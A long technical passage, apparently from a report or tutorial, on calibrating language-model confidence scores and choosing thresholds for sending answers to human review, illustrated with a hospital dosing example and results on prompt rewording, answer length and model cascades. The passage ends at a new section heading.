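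Suppose the 300 answers scored 0.90 had instead come in two batches of 150, one scored 0.88 and the other 0.92. The model got 126 right (84%) in the first batch and 114 (76%) in the second. Because accuracy fell as the score rose, the algorithm merges the batches and estimates 240 / 300, or 80%, for both.

No other nondecreasing correction achieves a better average score on the same data than isotonic regression, under any proper scoring rule. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, isotonic regression also estimated the true frequencies more accurately than binning in nearly every setting. The method is stable because it doesn't let the estimates fall as the score rises. Dimitriadis and colleagues call this condition natural because practitioners routinely dismiss falling estimates as artifacts. With language models, however, a fall may be real. If the highest-scoring answers include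 a popular misconception, they could be wrong more often than the answers just below them, and isotonic regression would hide this by averaging the two groups together. An operator should therefore also look at the raw counts for the top scores.

### Why expected calibration error can mislead

Studies of language models usually summarize the diagram with the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. For the hospital's record, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.10.

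Giving every answer a score of 0.80 would reduce the ECE to zero but raise the Brier score from 0.142 to 0.16. *JUCAL* (2026) attributes this flaw to ECE not being a proper scoring rule. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) included a constant estimator in its comparison, and that estimator had an ECE of 0.01.

A good confidence score can also have a poor ECE. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, imagine a model that is right half the time and a score that gives 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. A threshold of 0.5 would separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, but the ECE is 0.25. Giving every answer 0.5 would lower the ECE to zero, but then no threshold could separate them.

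The problem is worst for accurate models, which operators are most likely to trust with serious cases. According to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), uniformly high confidence produces a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. If a model gets 99% of doses right and scores every answer 0.98, its ECE is 0.01, but the gate cannot tell which 1% are wrong.

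### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Recalibration replaces the hospital's three scores with the observed frequencies:

0.98 → 0.94, 0.90 → 0.80, 0.70 → 0.45

The reliability term drops to zero on these answers, and the Brier score improves from 0.142 to 0.1257. Each group keeps the same answers and the groups stay in the same order, so resolution remains 0.0343 and the AUROC remains 0.78. Isotonic regression may create ties between neighbouring scores, but it never reverses their order.

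In rain forecasts for Niamey, the leading European ensemble system had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast. Miscalibration accounted for 0.066 of the system's score. Correcting this would have lowered the score to 0.200, better than two of its three competitors after the same correction. An operator who rejected a confidence score because of its raw Brier score could therefore be discarding useful information.

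The figure of 0.200 is too optimistic, because it was calculated on the same 92 forecasts used to fit the correction. Bröcker (2012), in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, shows that this procedure exaggerates what recalibration can achieve. The hospital's 0.1257 has the same problem, so an operator should test the new scores on answers that were not used to fit them.

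Subramani and colleagues tested recalibration on six open language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the raw product of the token probabilities with the recalibrated product and with a probe. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions, calling software tools and summarizing scientific papers. The raw product was overconfident on multiple choice and underconfident on the other two tasks, which had longer outputs.

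On the usefulness scale, a perfect gate scores 1 and a gate that gets every decision wrong scores 0. "High stakes" here means that an answer needs at least a two-thirds chance of being right before it is released.

| Task | Calibration error, raw | Calibration error, recalibrated | High-stakes utility, raw | Recalibrated | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
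| Tool calls | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Summaries | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On tool calls, recalibration removed nine-tenths of the calibration error but hardly changed utility at high stakes. The recalibrated scores clustered near the average accuracy, so they marked few answers as safe. The probe did better because its scores added information about which answers were right.

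The 0.92 for summaries is less impressive than it looks, because a gate can do well on this scale just by being cautious. If one missed error is as bad as 20 reviews, a gate that ignored the confidence score and sent all 1,000 of the hospital's answers to a pharmacist would get 0.83. An operator needs a scale on which that policy gets zero.

### When a case is worth reviewing

Meteorologists faced a similar problem with users who have to act on a forecast. A road authority, for example, can pay to grit the roads tonight or risk accidents on ice. Meteorologists describe such choices with the *cost-loss model*, which dates from the early twentieth century. ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* describes how the European forecasting centre adopted the model in the late 1990s to explain the value of probability forecasts.

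For an escalation gate, let C be the cost of one review and L the loss from one wrong answer that gets through. Assume for now that reviewers catch and correct every error they see, which real reviewers do not. Consider all the answers that have a probability q of being wrong. Reviewing one of them always costs C. Releasing it costs L if it is wrong and nothing otherwise, so the average cost is q × L. Review is cheaper when

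q × L > C, or q > C / L

The operator should review an answer when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost-loss ratio, C/L. If the score is calibrated, this means releasing answers that score at least 1 − C/L. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same threshold for language models. They prove that if a score is too high or too low by a constant amount, expected cost rises with the size of that bias.

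For a calibrated score, the threshold therefore depends on the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of a missed error. The hospital's threshold of 0.85 corresponds to a ratio of 0.15, so it is right if a missed error costs about seven times as much as a review. If a missed error costs 20 times as much, the threshold should be 0.95, and if it costs 1,000 times as much, the threshold should be 0.999.

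Low ratios are common outside medicine too. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists estimates of 0.03 for protecting drying raisins from rain, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. Richardson also notes that the model simplifies decisions by expressing every consequence as a number and assuming that the decision-maker cares only about the average result over many cases. A hospital that would pay extra to avoid a rare disaster should set L higher than its average financial loss.

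### Relative economic value

Richardson compares the savings from a forecast with the most that any forecast could save:

value = (baseline expense − expense with the gate) / (baseline expense − expense with perfect knowledge)

The baseline policy ignores the score and reviews either everything or nothing, whichever is cheaper. With perfect knowledge, the operator would review only the wrong answers. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 means the gate is no better than the baseline, and a negative value means it is worse.

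The table applies this to the hospital's 1,000 answers. Each missed error counts as one unit of expense, so at a cost-loss ratio of 0.15, for example, a review costs 0.15 units.

| Policy | Expense at a ratio of 0.15 | Expense at a ratio of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 150 | 50 |
| Review nothing | 200 | 200 |
| Review only the wrong answers | 30 | 10 |
| Gate on the raw score | 200 reviews + 90 errors = 120 | 500 reviews + 30 errors = 55 |
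| Gate on the recalibrated score | 500 reviews + 30 errors = 105 | 1,000 reviews + 0 errors = 50 |
| **Value of the raw gate** | **0.25** | **−0.125** |
| **Value of the recalibrated gate** | **0.375** | **0** |

At a review cost of 0.15, the threshold is 0.85. The raw gate releases the answers scored 0.98 and 0.90, with a retained error rate of 90 / 800, or 11%. This is below 15%, so the gate saves money compared with reviewing everything. But a set of released answers with an acceptable average error rate can include a group that should have been reviewed. Here, the answers scored 0.90 are wrong 20% of the time. Reviewing those 300 answers would cost 45 units, while their errors cost 60. After recalibration their score is 0.80, so the gate sends them to a pharmacist and saves 15 units.

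When a review costs 0.05 units, the threshold is 0.95. The raw gate releases the 500 answers scored 0.98. That score implies a 2% error rate, but 6% of the answers are wrong, and the loss from those 30 errors exceeds the 25 units saved on reviews. The hospital would do better to review everything. Recalibration lowers the top score to 0.94, which is below the threshold, so the gate sends every case to a pharmacist, avoiding the loss but saving nothing on reviews.

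When the cost-loss ratio is below the overall error rate, as it is here, reviewing everything is the baseline and the formula reduces to

value = coverage × (1 − retained error rate / cost-loss ratio) / overall accuracy

For the recalibrated gate at 0.15, this gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.06 / 0.15) / 0.8, or 0.375. The formula also applies to gates that researchers have described only by coverage and error rate. In Alves and Vermeersch's experiment with Gemma, the gates with a 5% error rate would have values of 0.38 for the probe and 0.09 for the token log-probability if a missed error counted as much as ten reviews.

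### The test for high stakes

For serious decisions, the cost-loss ratio is small, and the most confident group must have an error rate below it. If that group fails this condition and the score ranks the groups correctly, every other group fails too. Releasing any group would then cost more than reviewing it, wherever the operator sets the threshold.

Of the 500 answers in the hospital's top group, 30 (6%) are wrong, so using the score to skip reviews can save money only if a missed error costs less than about 17 reviews. If a wrong dose costs as much as 200 reviews, skipping review of the group would save money only if it contained at most two errors. Recalibration cannot help, because it changes the confidence assigned to the group without removing any errors from it.

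A group can also pass the test but be nearly useless if its coverage, the share of answers it includes, is too low. If the score identified only ten of 1,000 answers, all of them correct, releasing those ten would be safe, but pharmacists would still have to review the other 990.

Average accuracy cannot show whether a score passes. The hospital's overall accuracy of 80% is consistent with a top group that is right 94% of the time, as in this example, or with one that is always right.

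AUROC fails for two reasons. It depends only on ranking, so it stays at 0.78 after recalibration, even though the gate loses money at a ratio of 0.05 only when it uses the raw score. It also doesn't depend on how common errors are. If harder questions doubled the number of wrong answers in every group, the AUROC would still be 0.78, but the top group's error rate would rise from 6% to 11%.

A score with a lower AUROC can even make a better gate. For the same 1,000 answers, a second score could put 400 answers, all correct, in its top group and the other 600, including all 200 errors, in a single lower group.

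| | Original score, recalibrated | Second score, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.126 | 0.133 |
| Error rate in the top group | 6% | 0% |
| Value at a ratio of 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Value at a ratio of 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The original score does better on both summary measures, and an operator with a ratio of 0.30 should prefer it. For an operator with a ratio of 0.05, the original score is worthless, while the second achieves half of the possible savings.

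The Brier score doesn't reflect this because it averages over users with different cost-loss ratios. Richardson explains that the improvement in the Brier score over a constant forecast equals the overall value to users whose ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only 5% of these users have a ratio below 0.05. The Brier score is a reasonable summary for a forecaster who serves everyone, but a hospital needs to consider only its own ratios.

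A *Murphy curve* plots the avoidable expense at every possible threshold instead of averaging over thresholds. The area under it is the Brier score. A score whose curve is lower everywhere is better for every user. Dimitriadis and colleagues found such a case when they compared the solar flare forecasts of the US agency NOAA with those of the Korean agency. The curves for the two scores in the table cross, so the operator has to compare them at the relevant ratio.

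Summary measures can also disagree about real weather forecasts. Richardson examined forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, an event that occurred about 2% of the time. On scales where 0 means no skill and 1 is perfect, the forecasts scored 0.65 by a measure based on AUROC but only 0.06 by the Brier score. Users with low cost-loss ratios could benefit a great deal from the forecasts, while most other users had no reason to act on them, so either measure would have misled some users.

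### Severe errors and subgroups

So far every error has carried the same loss, but a tenfold overdose does far more harm than a wrong opening hour. Suppose that 27 of the 30 errors in the hospital's top group are trivial, each with a loss equal to five reviews, and three are dangerous, each with a loss equal to 1,000 reviews. An operator who considers only the typical error would use a ratio of 1/5, or 0.20, and release the group because its error rate is only 6%. The average loss per released answer is actually (27 × 5 + 3 × 1,000) / 500, or about 6.3 reviews, which is over six times the loss from checking it.

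To cover this case, the cost-loss rule multiplies the probability of each kind of error by its loss, adds the results, and calls for a review when the sum exceeds C. This requires a separate record for each level of severity, because a score that detects ordinary errors may not detect dangerous ones. Suppose there are six dangerous errors among the 1,000 answers: three in the top group, two in the middle and one at the bottom. The rates are then 0.6%, 0.7% and 0.5%, so a high score doesn't indicate a lower risk of dangerous error. The AUROC for separating right answers from dangerous ones is only 0.55. The overall AUROC of 0.78 doesn't show this, because it mostly reflects the other 194 errors.

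If a dangerous error is as bad as 1,000 reviews, the top group's rate of dangerous errors would have to be below 0.1% to justify skipping review. Even 500 answers without a dangerous error would be too few to establish that.

Subgroups need the same treatment, because a gate that relies on their average error rate can release risky answers or hold back safe ones. Suppose the top group consists of 400 questions about adults, with 8 wrong answers, and 100 about children, with 22. The error rates are 2% and 22%, and the overall rate is 6%. At a cost-loss ratio of 0.15, the recalibrated gate releases all the answers, although those about children are too risky. At 0.05, it releases none, although those about adults are safe enough. Releasing only the answers about adults would then raise the gate's value from 0 to 0.30.

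DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found errors of this kind in GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. They inferred the model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated, without using token probabilities. The estimate was 38 points too low for one category of loan applications and 27 points too high for one category of online comments, even though the average estimate of 80% was close to the actual accuracy of 78%. A gate relying on that estimate would have sent people loan decisions that the model could handle and let through its wrong judgments about comments.

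## How rewording the prompt or the answer changes the score

The hospital collected its 1,000 scored answers using a single instruction to the model. Patients asked questions in their own words, and the model was free to phrase its replies. A threshold fitted to those answers is useful only if similar cases keep similar scores when the wording of the instruction, the question or the reply changes.

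| What changes | Example | What an ideal score would do |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | "Answer with minimal words" replaces "Give only the answer" | Stay the same, provided the answer keeps its meaning |
| The question | "How much paracetamol can I take in a day?" replaces "What's the daily limit for paracetamol?" | Stay the same, unless the new wording adds or removes a relevant fact |
| The answer | "4,000 mg" or "8 grams" replaces "4 grams" | Stay the same for "4,000 mg" and fall for "8 grams" |

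The first row has an exception. If one instruction makes the model less accurate, answers given under it deserve less trust, even when a particular answer is the same as under another instruction.

### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

*Calibration Is Not Enough* turns these requirements into three measures:

robustness = 1 − average standard deviation of the scores across instructions

stability = 1 − average standard deviation of the scores across answers with the same meaning

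sensitivity = average of | D(largest, smallest) − D(largest, largest) |

The researchers compute each quantity for each question and then average over questions. For stability and sensitivity, they sample ten answers to each question and group them by meaning. D is the average absolute difference in score between two answers from different groups. Stability uses only the largest group.

Suppose two correct answers to a question score 0.80 and 0.90, and one wrong answer scores 0.55. The standard deviation of the correct pair is 0.05, so stability is 0.95. The average distance is 0.30 between a correct answer and the wrong one, and 0.05 within the correct group, counting each answer's distance of zero from itself. Sensitivity is the difference, 0.25. It would also be 0.25 if the correct answers had scored 0.50 and 0.60 and the wrong one 0.85. Sensitivity is easy to use because it needs no answer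 key, but it doesn't show whether correct answers score higher than wrong ones.

A simulation in the same paper shows that a score can do well on calibration and AUROC while ignoring the answer. Each of 100,000 questions has its own probability of being answered correctly, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and receives ten answers that are each correct with that probability. One of the simulated scores equals the question's probability. It is almost perfectly calibrated and reaches an AUROC of 0.83, because correct answers come mostly from easy questions and wrong ones from hard questions. Its sensitivity is zero because it gives all ten answers to a question the same score.

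A score of this kind can be informative for a gate that handles one answer per question, although the paper calls it uninformative in practice. With a threshold of 0.95, this score would release 5% of the answers, and only 2.5% of those would be wrong. It would fail if the model usually gave the right dose but occasionally wrote a wrong one, because both answers would get the same score.

Real scores can behave similarly. One method in the paper is a probe applied at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. Its sensitivity is 0.00, yet on SciQ, a set of science questions, its AUROC of 0.68 equals that of the likelihood score. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure, the probe reaches 0.82 and the likelihood score 0.84. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on graded answers. Still, a score that doesn't depend on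 the answer can rank cases about as well as one computed from the answer's own tokens.

### What the main experiment found

The researchers tested ten confidence methods on 11 models from five families, including GPT-4o and open models with up to 123 billion parameters. They used 1,000 test questions from each of four sets, and ten instructions that all asked for a short answer. Their "sequence likelihood" is the length-normalized version. Averaged over the models, it gave these results on the two sets that differ most:

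| | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Stability | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The score was better calibrated on SciQ, but it separated right answers from wrong ones much better on PopQA. An operator who went by calibration error would therefore trust it on SciQ and reject it on PopQA. The difference in calibration is probably due to accuracy. The models were nearly 50 percentage points more accurate on SciQ, so scores that are high on both sets would be close to the models' accuracy on SciQ and far above it on PopQA.

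A robustness of 0.94 means that the score for the same answer has an average standard deviation of about 0.06 across instructions, as it would if half the instructions gave one score and the other half gave a score 0.12 higher. That is small on a scale from 0 to 1. But an operator who considers a missed error 50 times as bad as a review needs a threshold of 0.98, so the scores at which an answer can be released span only 0.02.

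### How a new instruction flips a decision

One of the paper's worked cases is close to this average. The question is which element has the symbol Ti, and Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave the same answer in substance under all ten instructions. The scores were 0.79, 0.84, 0.87, 0.90, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.065. A gate set at 0.98 would release the answer under three of the instructions and send it to a person under the other seven. A gate set at 0.85 would release it under eight.

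If the paper lists the scores in the same order as the instructions, the two instructions that ended in "no other words or explanation" produced 0.99 and 1.00, and the two that asked for "minimal words" produced 0.79 and 0.84. Someone editing a prompt would probably not expect that change to matter. Asking the model for its confidence would not have solved the problem here, because its stated confidence was 1.00 under five of the instructions and 0 under the other five. On average, though, stated confidence was very robust.

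The robustness figure doesn't measure how often such flips happen, partly because it depends on the scale of the score. The paper also tested Platt scaling, which recalibrates the score by passing it through a fitted S-shaped curve. This raised robustness to 0.99 on both question sets and cut sensitivity to 0.04. In the Ti case, it narrowed the range of scores to 0.68–0.73, but a gate with its threshold moved from 0.98 to 0.73 would still release the answer under the same three instructions. An operator would do better to count the share of past cases whose scores cross the actual threshold when the instruction changes.

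The robustness figure also covers only the instructions that left the answer's meaning unchanged. Switching from the default instruction to one of the other nine changed the meaning about 16% of the time on SciQ and about 40% of the time on PopQA. A gate would also have to score those answers, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* does not show how their scores moved.

Bigger changes to the prompt change the score much more. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions from four sets. The prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then kept each answer fixed and computed its length-normalized likelihood after different prompts.

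| Text before the answer | Average score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt that produced the answer | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| The bare question | 0.15 | 0.57 |

Recalibration could not turn the second row into the first, because the rankings differ. Most of the difference came from the instruction. Adding a request for just a short guess brought the AUROC back up to about 0.72. This is probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so a one-word answer has a low probability even when the model can state the fact correctly. The effect on ranking was much smaller in multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter.

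An operator who scores each answer under the prompt that produced it avoids the worst of this. The risk is greater for an operator who can't get token probabilities from a closed model and uses an open one to score its answers. Under Kim and Kang's main prompt, answers that the same model had written under another instruction scored 0.19 lower on average than those it had written under the main prompt. A threshold fitted to a model's own answers therefore won't suit answers from elsewhere. *POSIX* (2024), an earlier index of prompt sensitivity, similarly compares a response's likelihood under the prompt that produced it with its likelihood under another prompt with the same intent.

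Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an explanation of why prompts with the same meaning give different probabilities. Let h₀ and h₁ be a model's internal states after reading two such prompts. If the states are close together, then

log p(token | h₁) − log p(token | h₀) ≈ gradient · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient measures how strongly the log-probability responds to a small change in the state. The difference in log-probability between two states is therefore at most roughly the length of the gradient times the distance between them. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones, whereas an image classifier brings pictures of the same class closer together as it processes them.

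This allows large differences in probability but doesn't prove that they occur, and the approximation is least reliable when the states are far apart. Liu and Chu got stronger evidence by forcing the two states to match at a chosen layer, which made the model less sensitive to the prompt. They also found that in nine of 11 models, the prompt template explained more of the variation in the next token's logit than the question did. All 11 models had at most 4 billion parameters. If larger models behave similarly, changing the template could invalidate a deferral threshold even when the questions stay the same.

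### Rewording the question

An operator can keep the instruction fixed but can't control how patients write. *Calibration Is Not Enough* holds every question fixed, so it doesn't test how patients' wording affects the score. It also covers only short factual answers in English.

In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase multiple-choice questions. In one comparison, a system kept every option whose token probability passed a threshold, which they set so that the right option would be kept in 90% of cases. They then checked how often it was.

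| Model, on a broad exam called MMLU | Original questions | Reworded questions, old threshold | Reworded questions, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0% | 86.5% | 88.9% |
| Phi-3-small | 90.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.8% | 90.1% | 90.4% |

For Llama, rewording the questions raised the share of lost right answers from 11.0% to 13.5%. Fitting a new threshold to reworded questions almost eliminated the loss. Qwen had no such loss, but the old threshold let through 2.55 options per question instead of 2.17. Each answer was a single letter, so competition between different wordings of the answer cannot explain these changes.

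Other experiments found smaller effects. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) compared a model's calibrated probabilities over a fixed list of possibilities before and after paraphrasing, in 24 scenarios. The probabilities stayed within a preset margin in at least 93.8% of cases, although changing the order of the evidence did affect them. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) looked at answers instead of scores, sorting replies to TruthfulQA questions into three classes. After paraphrasing, the share of GPT-4.1's answers in the largest class fell only from 76.3% to 73.7%. This is a net change, so answers that switched classes in opposite directions cancel out.

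Patients also make typing mistakes. Liu and Chu compared three kinds of small edit to general instructions given to a 4-billion-parameter model. Typos changed the model's internal state most, followed by spacing and punctuation errors, then synonyms. They attribute this to typos breaking words into unfamiliar tokens. If scores follow the same pattern, a test that uses only error-free paraphrases will underestimate how much scores vary in practice.

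Changing an irrelevant detail in a question can also change the score. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote 155 physics problems in four versions each, which differed only in one irrelevant detail. A computer algebra system checked that the correct answer stayed the same. They measured the log-probability that a model gave to the correct answer. In one problem, an object with a mass of 2 kg moves at 6 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 m², and the question asks for its kinetic energy. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules every time, but the log-probability of that answer fell by 1.03 between the smallest floor and the largest, so its probability fell by a factor of 2.8.

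If the answer had five tokens, a drop of that size would multiply the geometric mean of their probabilities by 0.81. A score of 0.95 would fall to 0.77, which would put a correct answer below the hospital's threshold of 0.85.

Mishra and colleagues counted a problem as sensitive if the log-probability fell by at least 0.5 in any of the three altered versions. The table gives the results for Qwen.

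| Detail that varied | Problems | Sensitive | Average of the largest drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant quantity, such as floor area | 35 | 34% | 0.5 |
| An irrelevant quantity in the same units as the answer | 100 | 53% | 1.3 |
| The units of a relevant quantity, such as 0.2 kW for 200 W | 5 | 100% | 9.0 |

Overall, Qwen was sensitive on half of the problems and Llama 3.1 8B on 23%. Both models were sensitive on only 25 problems, so a list of one model's risky questions would be a poor guide to the other's.

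Irrelevant quantities lowered the log-probability of the correct answer most when they nearly matched it. In one problem the correct torque was 6.928 N·m, and the text mentioned a separate machine with a torque of 3.5, 6.9, 10 or 14 N·m. At 6.9, the log-probability of the correct answer was 10 lower than at 3.5. Qwen got all four versions wrong, and it answered 6.84 in the 6.9 version. A gate would have used the score for 6.84, but the experiment did not measure that score. The results show that irrelevant numbers can shift a model's probabilities a great deal, but not how often a gate's decisions would change. Patients' messages are full of numbers, such as ages, tablet strengths and times of day, so a hospital has good reason to measure how often this happens.

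### Rewording the answer

The likelihood score's stability of 0.92 to 0.94 means that the score varies about as much across different wordings of one answer as it does for the same answer across instructions. An example of this problem is Llama 70B's answers when asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle.

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Concave | Yes | 0.82 |
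| Concave lens | Yes | 0.59 |
| Convex | No | 0.59 |

Adding the word "lens" to the correct answer, "concave", lowered its score by 0.23. "Concave lens" then had the same score as the wrong answer, "convex", so no threshold could separate them. A gate set at 0.70 would release "concave" but send "concave lens" to a person, although both are correct.

The likelihood score's average sensitivity of 0.17 to 0.20 is high compared with that of most other methods, but little of it has to do with correctness. Its sensitivity was 0.18 when two answers differed in meaning but were both right or both wrong, and 0.20 when one was right and the other wrong. The best method on this comparison asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of the word "True" as the score. Its sensitivity rose from 0.23 in the first case to 0.35 in the second.

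Verbalized confidence also depends on wording. Kim and Kang gave models two accepted names for the same answer and found that the standard name received 0.11 more confidence than an alternative. A correct answer received only 0.06 more than a plausible wrong one.

### Averaging over paraphrases

One remedy is to ask the same question in several ways and combine the results. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) defines two simple scores that use five phrasings of each question. The first is the average probability of the chosen answer across the phrasings, and the second is the share of phrasings that lead to that answer.

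Averaging scores across phrasings should make decisions more consistent. If the effects of wording were independent, the mean of six scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.024 instead of 0.06. But more consistent decisions aren't necessarily better. The ten scores in the Ti case average 0.91, so a gate at 0.98 would consistently send that answer to a person. Averaging also can't expose a mistake that every phrasing produces, such as an outdated dose limit that is most common in the training text. And a careless paraphrase might drop an important detail, such as the patient's weight.

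Xin and colleagues measured how rewording affects Qwen3-8B on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They set the thresholds on the original questions and tested them on reworded ones. Besides raw probabilities, they used a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict the right option.

| Score | Accuracy | Right option kept (target 90%) | Options kept | Options added or dropped after rewording |
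|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities, one wording | 65.7% | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Raw probabilities, average of six | 65.5% | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Classifier, one wording | 80.4% | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| Classifier, average of six | 80.3% | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

Averaging raw token probabilities across paraphrases made the results worse. The system lost the right option more often, and its choices changed more when the question was reworded. With the classifier, averaging reduced those changes by 16% but didn't change accuracy. Most of the improvement in the table came from training the classifier, not from averaging. Averaging also takes more computation, because the system has to write the paraphrases and run the model on each.

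A few extra model calls may cost far less than a pharmacist's time, so expense alone would not rule out averaging. The stronger objection is that these experiments do not show that averaging improves a gate based on token probabilities. For a multiple-choice task, the evidence suggests that it does not. Free-text answers might behave differently, but an operator would have to test that.

Some precautions take less work. An operator can keep the instruction fixed, score answers under the prompt that produced them, and fit a new threshold after every change to the prompt. Kim and Kang recommend setting the threshold in the context where the score will be used. The record used to fit the threshold should contain questions as patients type them, including typos.

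Fragile questions may also be detectable without paraphrasing them. Mishra and colleagues trained a probe to predict which physics problems would be sensitive to irrelevant details, and it reached an AUROC of 0.76. A simple classifier based on the spread of the model's next-token probabilities reached 0.73, a difference too small to be conclusive with 135 problems. Neither is reliable enough to be a safeguard by itself. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the stable problems, the simpler classifier missed 64% of the sensitive ones.

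## How answer length changes the score

Changing a correct answer from "concave" to "concave lens" lowered its score by 0.23. Adding whole sentences has a more predictable effect, which depends on how the software combines the token probabilities.

Suppose the hospital's model can answer a question about paracetamol in 5, 50 or 200 tokens. In a steady answer, every token has a probability of 0.98. In a doubtful answer, the token for the number of grams has a probability of 0.10 and every other token has a probability of 0.99.

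| Tokens | Steady: product | Steady: geometric mean | Doubtful dose: product | Doubtful dose: geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.096 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.061 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.018 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.98 |

With a threshold of 0.85 on the product, the gate releases steady answers of up to eight tokens and sends longer ones to a pharmacist. A 200-token answer would need an average token probability of 0.9992 to be released, so almost every long answer goes to review, whatever its quality.

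The geometric mean gives all the steady answers the same score, but it can hide a doubtful dose in a long answer. In a 5-token answer, the dose lowers the score to 0.63, and a pharmacist reviews the case. In a 50-token answer, the same dose leaves the score at 0.95, and the patient receives it unchecked. With these probabilities, an answer containing the dose passes the threshold once it reaches 16 tokens. A hospital that asked its model for friendlier, fuller replies could therefore send fewer doubtful doses to a pharmacist without noticing.

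At 200 tokens, neither score separates the two kinds of answer well. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for short answers and length-normalized ones for long answers, because raw values become very small as answers get longer. But using logarithms already solves that problem, and the longer the answer, the less a doubtful token changes the average.

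The lowest token probability would be 0.10 at every length, so it would flag the dose. However, a longer answer is more likely to contain an improbable token for a harmless reason, such as a choice between synonyms. If each token independently has a 1% chance of being improbable for such a reason, this affects 5% of 5-token answers, 39% of 50-token answers and 87% of 200-token answers.

### Handing cases to a larger model

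Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues described the opposite biases of the sum and the average in *Language Model Cascades* (2024). They studied systems in which a small model answers first and passes some cases to a larger one. Their main experiments used two sizes of FLAN-T5, a family of Google models from 2022.

When the small model translated French into English, the sum of log-probabilities scored notably long translations lowest, while the average tended to score short ones lowest. The model assigned higher probabilities to later tokens, which raised the average for long translations.

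The researchers also ranked the translations by how much the larger model would improve them. This ideal ranking also handed over long translations more often than short ones, but the difference was smaller than with the sum. Many of the longest outputs repeated a phrase over and over, so length was of some use in judging quality.

Gupta and colleagues instead used *quantiles*, which are values at chosen positions in the sorted list of token probabilities. For the four-token reply "4 grams per day", the sorted list is 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.99. The quantile at 0 is the lowest, 0.60, and the quantile at 0.5 is the median, 0.85. In the translation test, the quantile at 0 picked out repetition and unknown symbols, while the quantile at 0.8 picked out uncertain short translations.

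No single quantile worked best everywhere, so they trained a small neural network on several quantiles, the sum and the average. It predicted whether the larger model would be right and the small one wrong or, for translation, how much the larger model would improve the result. The table shows the combined system's quality, averaged over every possible share of cases handed over, relative to handing over cases chosen at random.

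| Task | Sum | Average | Lowest token | Quantile at 0.8 | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | −13.1% | +3.6% | −13.1% | +2.4% | +15.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | −2.6% | −0.3% | −2.0% | +7.3% | +10.4% |
| Questions in Swahili | +9.7% | −5.2% | +7.1% | −9.7% | +5.2% |
| French to English | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.8% | +2.2% | +3.0% |
| German to French | 0.0% | +0.5% | +0.3% | +2.8% | +3.6% |

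On trivia, choosing cases at random would have worked better than using the sum. The learned rule's 15.5% gain there is small in absolute terms, from about 0.084 to 0.097, because the models answered few of these questions correctly. The absolute gain on MNLI is larger, from about 0.64 to 0.71.

Gupta and colleagues call the learned rule the most consistent method. It beat both the sum and the average on nine of 17 data sets, tied with the better of them on two, and lost to it on six. The largest losses were on questions in Indonesian and Swahili, where the plain sum did well.

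The same approach could work for a hospital, with a different training target. If pharmacists catch every error, the rule only has to predict whether the model's answer is wrong, and the hospital can train it on graded answers. Gupta and colleagues improved most of their results further by using the larger model's internal states, but a hospital has no comparable data from a human reviewer.

### Giving some tokens more weight

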